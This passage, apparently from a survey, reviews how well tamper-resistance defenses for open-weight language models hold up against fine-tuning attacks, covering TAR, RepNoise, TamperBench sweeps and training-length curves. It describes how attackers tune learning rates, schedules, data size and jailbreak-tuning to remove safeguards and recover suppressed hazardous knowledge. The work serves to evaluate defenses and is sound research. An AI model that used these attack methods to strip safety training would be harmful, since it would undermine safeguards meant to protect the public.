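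Because this text was also about biology, the model might have learned some of the answers from it. But under some settings and seeds, training on the same text restored the scores on chemistry and cybersecurity questions too. Biology text is unlikely to teach cybersecurity, so at least some of the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

The first TAR model revealed hidden knowledge without any fine-tuning. The standard test presents each question as plain text and checks which of the letters A to D the model rates most likely as the next token. The model scored 24.0% on this test. Adding only the marker that normally opens a text raised the score to 39.8%. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or another language model read the full answers, accuracy was consistently above 45%.

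The results depend on how the answers are read as well as on the format. In the chat format with the opening marker, the TAR model scored 35.4% when only the first token was checked. The same scoring lowered the undefended model's score from 71.1% to 50.2%, probably because a chat answer often does not begin with a letter. Checking only the first token would therefore underestimate both models.

### The corrected model and its lost abilities

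After Qi and colleagues evaluated the first TAR model, its developers independently released a corrected one. The developers had found many biology texts in the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities, so the training had preserved some of the knowledge it was supposed to suppress. They removed those texts and retrained the model. At the developers' request, Qi and colleagues used the corrected model for their main results, including the reruns with new seeds and schedules.

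The corrected model stayed close to 25% in every prompt format, but it had become much worse at answering harmless biology questions. Qi and colleagues asked 100 of these and measured the perplexity of the answers, which is higher when the text is harder for another language model to predict. Perplexity was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first TAR model and 16.4 for the corrected one. When asked "What is microbiology?", the corrected model produced a string of code fragments and unrelated words in several languages.

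The problem extended well beyond biology:

| Test | Undefended | First TAR model | Corrected TAR model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
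| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

Tamirisa and colleagues measured their models' ability with MMLU, where the loss looks moderate. A model can do well on this multiple-choice test by rating the right letter highest, even if it cannot write a coherent sentence. The next three tests in the table require written answers, and the model often answered them with nonsense. A utility constraint based only on MMLU would therefore allow a model that has almost lost the ability to solve school mathematics problems.

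Qi and colleagues tried two prompt formats and reported the better score for each ability test, so a poor choice of format does not explain these losses. In the worse format, the corrected model solved only 0.1% of the mathematics problems.

In the last two rows, both TAR models answered more harmful requests than the undefended model did. TAR's biology version is meant to suppress hazardous knowledge, not to improve refusals, but Qi and colleagues suggest that its training may have made the model forget some of its earlier refusal training.

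### What the defenses may still be worth

Qi and colleagues credit the teams behind both defenses with early progress. They write that the methods may still require attackers to use more resources in some cases, and that later versions may do better. TAR did make some attacks less reliable, although the best of five runs succeeded.

They also distinguish between stopping every determined attacker and keeping an ordinary user from removing a safeguard by accident. A defense that fails at the first may still help with the second, as long as its developer claims only that. RepNoise's failure after training on 100 harmless examples is only weak evidence against this. Earlier researchers had written or selected those examples for their tendency to undo safety training, so the examples are not typical of what an ordinary user would choose.

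Saying that a defense makes attacks take more compute is a weaker claim than saying that it is durable. To test the weaker claim, an evaluator would have to report the average number of runs and amount of compute an attacker needs to reach a given level of harm. If each run succeeds with probability q, the attacker needs 1/q runs on average. A defense that lowers q from 1 to 0.2 therefore makes an attack take five times as many runs on average, which may deter a casual user but not a well-funded group.

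### Checking that the attack has stopped improving

Carlini and colleagues check an attack by doubling its number of steps. An evaluator can also try larger steps and more restarts. When these changes no longer increase the damage, the attack has saturated, at least in the settings the evaluator varied. Before that point, a defense may look strong mainly because the attack is weak.

Jiang (2026) ran this check on simulated robot control policies in *Median Temporal Ensembling*. Most of these policies are diffusion models that generate a short sequence of arm movements from camera images. The attack places a patch in the camera's view, with a pattern computed to make the robot fail. Jiang first rebuilt a published patch attack with the settings in its paper and got about the same result as with the released patch. Jiang then raised only the step size.

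Without an attack, the undefended robot moved a can into a bin in 98.5% of attempts. Under the attack with its published settings, it succeeded in 18.5%. Increasing the step size fivefold lowered this to 3.0%, and increasing it another tenfold lowered it only to 2.5%, so the attack had nearly stopped improving at five times the published step size.

Jiang then used the same attacks to judge a defense that trains the robot's image-processing network to respond less to the patch. The measure is the share of the lost performance that the defense restores:

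recovered share = (defended − undefended) / (clean − undefended)

Here "clean" is the undefended robot's success rate without an attack. This measure adjusts for stronger attacks, which leave more performance to restore.

| Attack | Undefended success | Defended success | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released patch | 17.5% | 53.5% | 44.4% |
| Five times the published step size | 3.0% | 12.5% | 9.9% |
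| Fifty times the published step size | 2.5% | 9.5% | 7.3% |

As intended, the defense's training reduced the network's gradient with respect to the image to about a tenth of its previous size. But the attack uses only the sign of each gradient component, which determines whether a pixel value is raised or lowered. A gradient of 0.01 therefore causes the same change to the image as a gradient of 0.1.

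A second defense held up better against a different attack, which corrupts some of the camera images. The robot makes several overlapping predictions for each moment and normally averages them. Jiang replaced the average with the median, which stays within the range of the uncorrupted predictions if fewer than half are corrupted. The recovered share was 82% with a 50-step attack, 75% with 200 steps and 78% with 500 steps.

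Against the patch, however, the median did no better than the average, because the patch shifts all the predictions in nearly the same way. The robot's success rate was 19% with either method. Saturation under one kind of attack therefore doesn't show that a defense will withstand other kinds.

Noise can also make it hard to judge whether an attack has saturated. In the test with corrupted images, the undefended robot's success rate fell from 78% at 50 attack steps to 56% at 200, then rose to 64% at 500. A longer attack should not help the robot, and Jiang found that repeating one 50-attempt test could shift the success rate by 8 points. Evaluators need several runs at each number of steps before they can distinguish a plateau from random variation.

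Evaluators should also look for the plateau on the defended model. The undefended model helps confirm that the attack works, but a defense can change how much effort an attack needs. Attacks on adversarial logit pairing took more steps to succeed, and attacks on the TAR model needed a more stable training schedule. In both cases, an evaluator who stopped once the attack worked well on the undefended model would have overestimated the defense.

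### Letting a program search the attack settings

Tuning an attack by hand takes time and depends on the evaluator's skill. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) automated this tuning for the fast minimum-norm attack, an existing attack on image classifiers. The attack looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, rather than testing changes of a fixed size, so one run shows how accuracy falls as the allowed change grows.

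The researchers divided the attack into interchangeable parts, including three loss functions and three optimizers. One optimizer can use either of two step-size schedules and the other two use none, which gives 12 attack variants. For each variant, they ran a Bayesian search of 32 trials, with the first eight chosen almost at random and the other 24 based on the results so far. The search looked for the settings that gave the smallest median change to the images. The researchers then ran the three best variants on 1,000 images held out of the search. For three of the 12 classifiers, they reported only the best variant.

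Mura and colleagues tested classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attack. The top-ranked variant in their search lowered accuracy under attack by 1.9 to 3.9 percentage points more than the default version did, far less than the 66-point drop for logit squeezing. Finding only small further losses supports the earlier estimates but cannot prove them.

Mura and colleagues report that their method did better than a strong rival attack, which adjusts its own step size, on 10 of the 12 classifiers. For nine of the classifiers, they used the best result from three variants on the test images, while the rival had two versions. The comparison is closer if only the variant ranked first in the search counts, with the method winning on seven classifiers, tying on one and losing on four. Taking the best of three is a fair way to find weaknesses, but it favors the method with more attempts.

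The search has to start again for every model because the best settings differ. This is quick for image classifiers. One attack on 128 images took about 7.5 seconds, and all 32 trials took 263 seconds, including 23 seconds for choosing the settings. Fine-tuning attacks are much slower. A strong attack on RepNoise takes 26 minutes. At that rate, running 32 trials for each of 12 variants would take 166 hours, or about a week, not including the time to score the answers.

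An evaluator with less compute can start by diagnosing the attack, as Qi and colleagues did with TAR. They used the attacker's loss curve to single out the learning-rate schedule, and so found a reliable attack without a large sweep. An automated search might have found the same weakness, but only if its range included a suitable schedule.

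## Standardized attack sweeps across many models and defenses

Rerunning one defense with better attack settings can show that it fails, but not how it compares with other defenses, because evaluators and developers all use different attacks and measures of harm. Hossain and colleagues cite a review in which developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers found that the best defenses held for only several hundred. Their benchmark, TamperBench, applies the same attacks, search procedure and scores to every model.

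The main experiment covers 21 open-weight language models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to eight billion weights each. Some are base models, trained only to predict text. Others also had post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and usually to refuse harmful requests. Five are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added a defense, and Hossain's team used the weights those researchers released.

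The benchmark has nine attacks. Two fine-tune the model on harmless text, to represent a user who damages the safeguards by accident. Six fine-tune it on harmful examples: one changes all the weights, one trains only an adapter, one uses French text, and three are forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which teaches the model to obey a specific jailbreak prompt. The ninth, an embedding attack, perturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

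### From 40 trials to one score

For each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, a Bayesian search runs 40 trials. In each trial, the Optuna software proposes a configuration, the attack runs with those settings, and the attacked model answers the StrongREJECT prompts and a sample of 560 MMLU-Pro questions. The search varies the learning rate, number of steps, learning-rate schedule and prompt format, as well as the adapter's rank for attacks that train one. It does not vary the optimizer, batch size or training data.

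After the 40 trials, the program discards every configuration that cost the model more than a tenth of its original MMLU-Pro score. From the rest it picks the one with the highest StrongREJECT score:

maximize H(a) over the trials with U(a) ≥ 0.9 · U₀

Here H(a) is the StrongREJECT score after attack configuration a, U(a) is the MMLU-Pro score after the same attack, and U₀ is the MMLU-Pro score before any attack. If a model starts at 0.44 on MMLU-Pro, the floor is 0.396. A trial that scores 0.91 on StrongREJECT and 0.30 on MMLU-Pro therefore does not count, but one that scores 0.84 and 0.41 does.

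Sweeping eight attacks across 21 models takes 6,720 trials, but each sweep has only 40. The adapter attacks have 144 combinations of steps, schedule, prompt format and rank, plus a learning rate that ranges over a factor of 1,000. Forty trials can't cover every combination, so the search depends on each trial's results being a useful guide to how similar settings will perform.

Some of the 40 trials may not be useful. Optuna optimizes only the harm score during the search, and the ability limit applies afterward. If the settings that raise the harm score most also ruin the model, Optuna will keep trying similar settings, and the final choice may come from a handful of valid trials. A search that accounted for the limit from the start might find stronger attacks in the same number of trials.

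Hossain and colleagues did not sweep the embedding attack. They used a single configuration that earlier researchers had found effective. One run of this attack takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack, so 40 trials on one model would take about as much as 300 fine-tuning runs. This weakens any comparison between attacks on activations and attacks on weights, because only the weight attacks were tuned over 40 trials. The problem matters most for contrastive representation learning (CRL), one of the five released defenses, because its developers meant it to stop attacks on prompts and embeddings.

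### Worst case and average

Each model now has nine harm scores, one for each attack. TamperBench reports two summaries of them:

SR_max = the highest of the nine scores

SR_mal-avg = the average over the malicious attacks

Suppose one model scores 0.85 under all seven malicious attacks, while another scores 0.85 under one of them and 0.25 under the other six. Both have a worst case of 0.85, but their averages are 0.85 and 0.34. The robustness claim depends only on the worst case, although the average is more relevant to an attacker who doesn't know which attack will work.

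The average only roughly indicates how much searching an attacker would have to do. Each score in it is the best of up to 40 trials, so an attack that succeeds in one of 40 trials counts the same as one that succeeds in all of them. The average shows how many kinds of attack work, but the share of valid trials above some level of harm would better measure how carefully an attacker has to tune them.

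### What the sweeps found

All 21 models had a worst-case harm score above 0.74 while keeping at least 90% of their MMLU-Pro score. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most damaging attack. Harm scores rose further when the researchers raised the allowed loss in MMLU-Pro score from 10% to 20%, most clearly in two of the smaller Qwen3 models.

Post-training had opposite effects in the two main families. The table gives the average StrongREJECT score over malicious attacks, as assigned by a small fine-tuned model.

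| Model | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |

The gap is only 0.03 for both of the 8B pairs, which is too small to justify choosing between them. In an earlier version of the benchmark, Hossain and colleagues examined the parts of the score separately and found that attacked Llama base and instruction-tuned models refused about equally often. The instruction-tuned models scored higher because their harmful answers were better written. A small base model may therefore score low because it answers all questions badly.

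Most of the defenses made little difference. On the same scale, undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.76 and the CRL version 0.70. The TAR version did much better, at 0.41, but its general ability was already poor before any attack, with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.18 versus about 0.45 for the undefended model.

Some of that loss came from the format of the answers. TAR's model failed to give a letter in 22% of its answers, often writing out one of the options instead, and the scoring program marked these as wrong. When a language model graded the answers, the score rose to 0.24. The other four defended models scored 0.40 or more, so TAR had also made the model worse at answering the questions. The same damage could partly explain its lower harm score.

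TamperBench also includes the team's own code for seven published defenses, so that users can train a defended model from scratch. Two of these defenses lowered the Llama 3 8B models' scores on MMLU-Pro from about 0.4 to 0.08. One was CTRL, which rewrites training data into text that is more predictable to a model. When the team fine-tuned the model on the same mix of data without the rewriting, it failed in the same way, so the rewriting was not to blame. The researchers suspect the training settings or the choice of data, which a defense sweep might correct. The other was T-Vaccine, which adds disturbances to selected layers during safety training. Its model often refused harmless questions and answered many of the others wrongly.

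### A stronger sweep and a different winner

TamperBench shows how much a verdict on a defense can depend on attack strength. In the abstract for a 2026 workshop, Hossain and colleagues called Triplet "often the most robust and capability-preserving defense". Triplet is another name for CRL and comes from the triplet loss used in training. In that version of the benchmark, it lowered the average over malicious attacks by 0.25 compared with the undefended model. In the later version, the gap is 0.06 under the small fine-tuned judge. The later abstract doesn't name a best defense and concludes that current ones "largely fail to withstand attack sweeps".

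Both versions used 40 trials per sweep, and most of the changes were outside the search. The later attacks trained on far more harmful examples (about 20 times as many for ordinary harmful fine-tuning), and the longest could run for twice as many steps. The number of MMLU-Pro questions also rose from 140 to 560. Part of the change in CRL's result may come from the scoring, since the two gaps may have been scored by different versions of the judge. But the earlier version's worst-case results were already a warning, because Triplet's score was only 0.01 below the undefended model's.

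A side experiment suggests that the change in training data was the important one. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers ran 70 trials of a harmful fine-tuning attack in three forms. Letting the search choose among more optimizers made almost no difference, but giving the attack a larger set of harmful examples raised the best scores to around 0.7 with a similar loss of ability. TamperBench still fixes the amount of data, now at a higher level, so its figures remain lower bounds for an attacker who can collect more.

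### Defenses at their default settings

TamperBench tunes its attacks over 40 trials but tests most defenses with only one configuration. The five released models use the configurations their developers chose, and the defenses the team implemented itself mostly use the settings in the original papers.

Those settings may suit only the original model. RepNoise needed a learning rate 50 times as high when its developers moved it from one Llama 2 model to a larger one. Hossain's team trained CTRL for 5 epochs instead of the recommended 50, because the longer training made the model forget too much. For SDD, which trains a model to give fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests, they used 40 times the published learning rate because the published one had little effect. These changes were sensible, but they fall well short of a hyperparameter search.

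The team checked that its versions of the defenses could work in some setting. For example, Booster lowered the StrongREJECT score after an adapter attack on Llama-2-7B from 0.18 to 0.03. The team found no protection from RSN-Tune, which retrains only the neurons that seem to matter for safety, but it found none with the original developers' code either.

TamperBench also tests some defenses against attacks they were not built for. T-Vaccine's developers tested it on fine-tuning data in which 10% of the examples were harmful, as might happen when a customer of a fine-tuning service tries to hide harmful examples among harmless ones. TamperBench's malicious attacks use only harmful examples. Failure against these attacks rules out T-Vaccine as protection for published weights, but it does not contradict its developers' results.

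Comparisons at fixed settings are still common. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026), which proposes a new way to keep fine-tuning safe, uses a single configuration for each rival defense in every experiment. If a method loses such a comparison, its supporters can object that nobody tuned it. TamperBench includes an experiment that tests this objection.

### Tuning a defense and then searching again

Hossain and colleagues chose two defenses for this test. The first was Booster, which tries to make the first step of harmful fine-tuning less effective. In simplified form, it minimizes

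L_safe(θ) + λ · [L_harm(θ) − L_harm(θ′)]

where θ stands for the model's weights and θ′ for the same weights after one step of harmful fine-tuning of size α. L_safe is low when the model refuses as it should, and L_harm is low when the model is good at producing harmful answers. The bracket is the progress an attacker would make in one step, and λ sets how much the training cares about reducing it. The second defense was TAR-V, a variant of TAR taken from the code that T-Vaccine's developers published. Where the original TAR simulates an attack of 64 steps, TAR-V simulates a single step.

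First, the researchers tried different settings for a weakened attack on the undefended model and kept the most harmful configuration. They then tuned each defense against that one configuration. In each of 30 trials, Optuna chose settings for the defense, and the program trained a defended model, attacked it, and returned the StrongREJECT score for Optuna to minimize. Finally, the researchers searched the attack settings again, this time against the tuned defenses.

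This takes 40 attacks for the first sweep, 30 for tuning, and 40 for each new sweep against the winning candidate, instead of 1,200 for a full sweep against every candidate.

The search probably uses a weakened attack to spread out the candidates' scores. If the full attack pushes every candidate to about 0.85, Optuna can't distinguish a slightly better defense from a slightly worse one. However, the settings that work best against the weakened attack may have no value against a stronger one.

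The tuning improved the defenses against the weakened attack. The largest gain was for Booster on Qwen3-8B, where the StrongREJECT score fell from 0.56 to 0.07, with smaller gains elsewhere. The loss of general ability was also smaller in five of six cases, so the lower harm scores did not generally come from damaging the model. But every version scored 0.82 or more under the strong attack.

The last stage makes this result informative. If the researchers had stopped after the second, they could have reported that carefully tuning Booster's settings cuts harm by almost nine tenths. That figure would have been correct only for one attack configuration, chosen because it worked well on a different model. Defended models can need different attack settings, as TAR and adversarial logit pairing did. Tuning a defense over thirty trials against a fixed attack favors any settings that make that attack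 less effective, even if the model remains vulnerable to other attack settings. A new search for attack settings tests whether it does.

The experiment also partly answers the complaint about default settings. The search found settings that worked much better against the attack it was given, which suggests the search itself was not at fault, but those settings did not protect the model from the strong attack. Poor defaults therefore don't fully explain Booster's failure. Both defenses prepare for a single step of harmful training, which may be why they fail against an attack that takes hundreds of steps.

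The argument has gaps. Booster's search space has 12 settings, and the eight that take only a few listed values allow 5,184 combinations by themselves, so 30 trials sample very little of it. A search that used the strong attack throughout might have found a better configuration, provided that some configuration did well enough to guide it. And since TAR-V is a much weaker simulation than TAR, its failure is weak evidence about what tuning could do for the original.

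*A Few Steps Further* (2026) offers some independent support. It chose the settings of four defenses using a score that combined harm and general ability, then fine-tuned the defended models on 9,000 harmful examples. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all four ended close to the undefended model. The exception was a defense called VAA, which did not fail on another chat model, Zephyr-7B.

### Does the best of 40 exaggerate the harm?

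For each attack, TamperBench reports the winning trial's score on the same prompts that the search used, so some of that score will be luck. If chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 0.03, the highest score among 40 equally harmful configurations will be about 0.065 too high on average. A model's worst-case score is the highest of 321 trials, which adds a little more upward bias.

An attack that succeeds because of a lucky seed can still do real harm, so its score is inflated only by the judge's mistakes or a convenient set of prompts. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), which examines automated model selection on 58 datasets, suggests that this inflation may be small. With 80 candidates, choosing the winner on the test data raised its score by 0.27 percentage points, about a fifth of what a standard formula predicts. The formula assumes that the candidates' errors are independent, but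 the candidates all answered the same questions, so an easy set raised every score and gave the winner no advantage. Some of the gap also arises because the two figures measure slightly different things. The trials in a TamperBench sweep also share their prompts.

TamperBench also uses one configuration for all prompts. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that picking the best of many attack configurations separately for each prompt can overstate the strength of any single attack.

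None of this changes the finding that every model reached 0.74, but comparisons between models need more care. The undefended model gets the same 40 trials as the defended ones, so the bias might cancel when we subtract one score from the other. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested the general idea on pairs of systems with identical true performance. When both systems had equally large searches, a given system had the higher best score 48% of the time, about what chance would produce. As the searches became more unequal, the system with the larger search won up to 94% of the time.

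Giving each model 40 trials may not make the searches equal, because the ability limit can discard more trials for one model than for another. If results varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.03 for both models, luck would raise the best attack result by 0.046 for a defended model with 10 valid trials and by 0.065 for an undefended model with 40, making the defense look 0.019 better than it is. Noise can also differ between models. Attacks on TAR gave erratic results in earlier tests. If the standard deviation were 0.04 for the defended model and 0.02 for the undefended one, taking the best of 40 trials would raise the defended model's attack result by about 0.04 more than the undefended model's, making the defense look worse than it is.

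These amounts are too small to explain TAR's lead of 0.35 over the undefended model, but they could explain some or all of CRL's lead of 0.06. Retesting each winning configuration on new prompts would show how much of CRL's lead is real.

A budget of 40 trials is also better suited to finding damage than to ranking defenses. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compares methods for training simulated agents, with 200 trials for each method and dataset. On tasks with continuous movements, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the methods took more trials to settle. Among the best quarter of configurations, changing the seed affected scores about as much as changing the settings. Fine-tuning attacks may behave differently, but this result is a reason not to read much into the order of two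 defenses with close scores.

### An ability limit that moves with the model

The limit on lost ability is relative to each model's starting score, so an undefended model that starts at 0.45 on MMLU-Pro has a floor of 0.405. The TAR model starts at 0.18 and has a floor of 0.162, not far above the roughly 0.1 expected from guessing. The limit therefore excludes an attack that leaves the undefended model at 0.40 but allows one that leaves the TAR model at 0.17.

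This makes the test harder for TAR in one respect, because the search may count harmful answers from a model that is too weak to be very useful. If every model had the same floor of 0.405, few attacks on the TAR model would count unless the fine-tuning also restored its lost abilities.

Measurement error adds to the difficulty. On 560 questions, the limit of a tenth of the model's score is about 25 correct answers for the undefended model, or roughly two standard errors. For TAR it is 10 answers, or about one standard error, so random error can easily change whether a given attack counts. In the earlier version, with 140 questions, the limit for the undefended model was also only about one standard error.

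The benchmark uses MMLU-Pro as a proxy for general ability, and the researchers checked this on 48 pairs of model and attack. In the 28 pairs where MMLU-Pro fell by at least 10%, scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and one of the coding tests usually fell by at least 10% too, in 79% to 89% of cases depending on the test. That supports discarding those attacks. But the selection rule also keeps attacks that leave MMLU-Pro intact, and the 28 cases can't show whether models with intact MMLU-Pro scores kept their other skills. Changes on LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, had no correlation with changes on MMLU-Pro. A model could therefore stay within the MMLU-Pro limit and still have lost the specialist ability that would make its harmful answers dangerous, or keep that ability and exceed the limit.

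### Small models and large ones

Most of the evidence comes from models with at most eight billion parameters, and all five released defenses protect the same model. Hossain and colleagues also tested models with 32 and 70 billion parameters. Sweeps at that size take a lot of compute, because each of the 40 trials requires fine-tuning the whole model or an adapter and then scoring hundreds of answers.

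What a harm score means depends on the size of the model. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* compares models from 0.5 billion to 405 billion weights, with and without their safeguards, on dangerous knowledge of biochemistry and hacking. Larger models showed more dangerous capability once the safeguards were removed. StrongREJECT rates whether an answer is willing, specific and convincing, which a small model can manage without knowing much. If a defense fails equally on two models and both score 0.8, the larger one could therefore pose a much greater risk.

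## Training length: following harm and ability as an attack continues

A TamperBench trial runs an attack for a set number of steps and scores the model only at the end. If the attack stops too early, the model may look safe only because harm has not yet risen. If it runs too long, it may ruin a model that was harmful and capable a few hundred steps earlier. An evaluator can catch both errors by scoring harm and ability repeatedly during the attack and plotting them against the number of steps.

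Write H(t) and U(t) for the model's harm and ability after t attack steps. The attacker can save a copy at any step and keep the best one, so a claim that a defense lasts for T steps means

H(t) < φ for every t ≤ T with U(t) ≥ u

The defense breaks at the first step where harm reaches φ and ability is still at least u. Suppose an undefended model reaches that point after 30 steps and a defended one after 300. The defense would look successful if tested only at step 200 and worthless if tested only at step 1,000. Plotting harm and ability throughout the attack shows that the defense delays this point tenfold.

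### The developer's training length and the attacker's

A developer has to set the length of defense training before releasing the weights. An attacker decides how long to train after the release, and can keep going if the first attempt fails. For this reason, *A Few Steps Further* argues that a developer cannot win simply by training for longer.

Longer defense training may not help. RepNoise lost its protection when its developers trained for two epochs (passes over the data) instead of one. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found in *DETER* that timing also matters. They suppressed medical knowledge during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict general text. They removed the most strongly medical documents from the training data and, at regular intervals, took a training step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

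These suppression steps began either at the start of pretraining or 60% of the way through, with the same number of steps in both cases. In a model with 521 million weights, the early start made the medical knowledge take 13.5 times as much fine-tuning to recover as filtering alone did. The late start raised this to 16 times but did more damage to the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. Making each suppression step stronger also helped, but beyond a certain strength it mostly harmed general ability.

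### Six defenses over three epochs

*A Few Steps Further* tests six defenses on each of four chat models: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. The researchers attacked every defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs, and attacked the undefended models in the same way. Each attack lasted three epochs over 9,000 harmful examples, or 3,375 steps. The researchers saved 21 checkpoints during each attack and used a StrongREJECT judge to score each checkpoint on 1,000 held-out harmful prompts. They measured ability as the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

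In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the undefended model finished at 0.528 and all six defended models within 0.013 of it. Other results at the highest learning rate varied more:

| Defense and model | Harm during the attack | Ability at release | Ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B | Rises from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
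| CTRAP on Zephyr-7B | Rises from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3-8B | Peaks at 0.363, ends at 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr-7B | Never exceeds 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine clearly succeeded, since the model became both more harmful and more capable. With CTRAP, ability fell by 13%, so the final model would exceed TamperBench's 10% limit, although an earlier checkpoint might meet it. Testing VAA on Qwen3-8B only at the end would miss the peak in harm, because by then harm had fallen by a third and ability was down to about the level of guessing.

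VAA on Zephyr-7B is the one clear case of lasting resistance, and it held at all three learning rates. But even before any attack, VAA had lowered the model's ability score by more than a third from the undefended model's 0.664.

The count of 72 is weaker evidence than the average rise and the results on Llama-3.1-8B. It includes rises as small as 0.022, and the runs cover only 24 defended models, each attacked at three learning rates. The paper describes most of the defenses as delaying harm, but in most runs harm rose within the first epoch, over the same range of training as in the undefended model, so any delay in those runs was modest.

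Each run used a single seed, and every attack used the same dataset and training objective. Later epochs repeated the same 9,000 examples, so the experiment tests longer training but not more data. The researchers also used the ability tests to choose the settings of four defenses, so those defenses may have started with slightly lucky ability scores, which would exaggerate their later losses.

The early part of the curves may also understate the damage a short attack can do. The learning rate rose gradually over the first 337 steps, a common practice called warmup, and 15 of the 21 checkpoints fall within that period. An attacker who wanted only 100 steps would use a shorter warmup and might do more damage by step 100. A separate run for each of the 21 lengths, with its own schedule, would correct this but take 10,516 steps per curve, about three times as many as one long run.

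### Four loss templates

The same paper surveys 15 defenses against harmful fine-tuning and sorts their training losses into four templates. All four start from an ordinary alignment loss, L_align = L_safe + L_useful, which keeps the model safe and useful at release. They differ in how they represent the future attacker.

Vaccine, VAA and several others train the model to stay safe under small disturbances to its activations or weights:

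max over δ in Δ of L_align(θ + δ) + λ · L_useful(θ)

The protection covers only the disturbances in the set Δ. Suppose Δ contains every change to the weights of length at most ρ, and each attack step moves the weights by at most s. The attacker then needs at least ρ/s steps to leave Δ. Doubling ρ doubles that minimum, but a large ρ makes it harder to keep the model useful.

RepNoise tries to remove harmful information from the activations:

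L_align(θ) − β · L_harm(θ) + α · R_purge(θ)

This is a general form of the RepNoise loss, with L_harm for the ascent term and R_purge for the noise term. The loss acts on the model's activations during defense training, but nothing in it prevents later training from rebuilding useful ones.

TAR, Booster and CTRAP simulate an attack and then judge the result:

L_align(θ) + λ · R(θ′)

Here θ′ is the weights after the simulated attack, and R penalizes whatever the developer wants to avoid at that point. Booster penalizes progress toward harmful answers. CTRAP instead rewards a broken model, so that harmful training will destroy the abilities the attacker wants to keep. The simulation is short (one step for Booster and CTRAP, 64 for TAR), and the loss does not directly constrain what happens afterward.

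The last template ties harmful learning to a loss of ability without simulating an attack:

L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ)

One such defense, SEAM, trains the model so that the gradient on harmful examples, g_harm, points against the gradient on useful tasks, g_useful. An attack step of size η then changes the loss on useful tasks by about

−η · (g_useful · g_harm)

This is positive when the gradients oppose each other, so the model gets worse at useful tasks as it learns harmful ones. But the formula is accurate only for small steps near the released weights. Both gradients change as the attack proceeds, and they may stop opposing each other.

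These arguments explain why none of the losses guarantees lasting protection. They don't show that protection must fail as soon as an attack exceeds what the loss covers, because a model trained against 64 simulated steps might also resist 1,000. Only experiments can settle that. The six defenses in the experiment cover three of the templates, and none tries to remove harmful information as RepNoise does.

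### One score for the whole curve

Curves are hard to rank when there are many of them. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, reduce each one to a single number, the tamper resistance integral:

TRI = ∫ S(t) · U(t) dt, from t = 0 to T

S(t) is safety, which they define as one minus accuracy on hazardous biology questions, and U(t) is average accuracy on three general tests. They attack each model for 500 steps, score it every 100 steps, and estimate the area under the curve from those points. Their results range from 0.145 to 0.358, so they evidently divide the area by the number of steps.

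Two hypothetical defenses both start with a safety (S) of 0.75 and end with 0.35, while ability (U) stays at 0.6. The product S · U falls from 0.45 to 0.21 in both cases, but defense A holds until step 400, while defense B fails by step 100.

| Step | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | TRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S · U for defense A | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.426 |
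| S · U for defense B | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.234 |

Measuring only before and after the attack would show a tie in this case. Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply safety by ability at each step and then take the area under the resulting curve, so a model cannot score highly by being safe at one time and useful at another.

The integral is a poor test of the robustness claim because a defense can raise its score by delaying an attack without preventing it. An attacker facing defense A has a harmful and capable model by step 500, despite the defense's high average up to step 400. The score also depends on when the evaluator stops the attack. If both attacks ran for 5,000 steps and nothing changed after step 500, A would score 0.232 and B 0.212, so A would lose most of its advantage.

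Dahlgren and Muhamed's ranking of 11 models shows how hard the score is to interpret. The top two, Phi-3-Mini and Qwen3 1.7B, have no special defense against tampering. A version of Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. That 0.005 gap is much smaller than the 0.022 change in the undefended model's score when Dahlgren and Muhamed changed the attack's batch size, the number of examples processed in each step. The comparison also mixes two generations of Llama.

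TAR came last, with a score of 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was 0.917 and its average ability 0.144, whereas guessing on four-option questions would give about 0.75 and 0.25. So the model must often have failed to give a valid answer, which the scoring counted as safety on the hazardous questions and as inability on the others.

### Leaving the knowledge out

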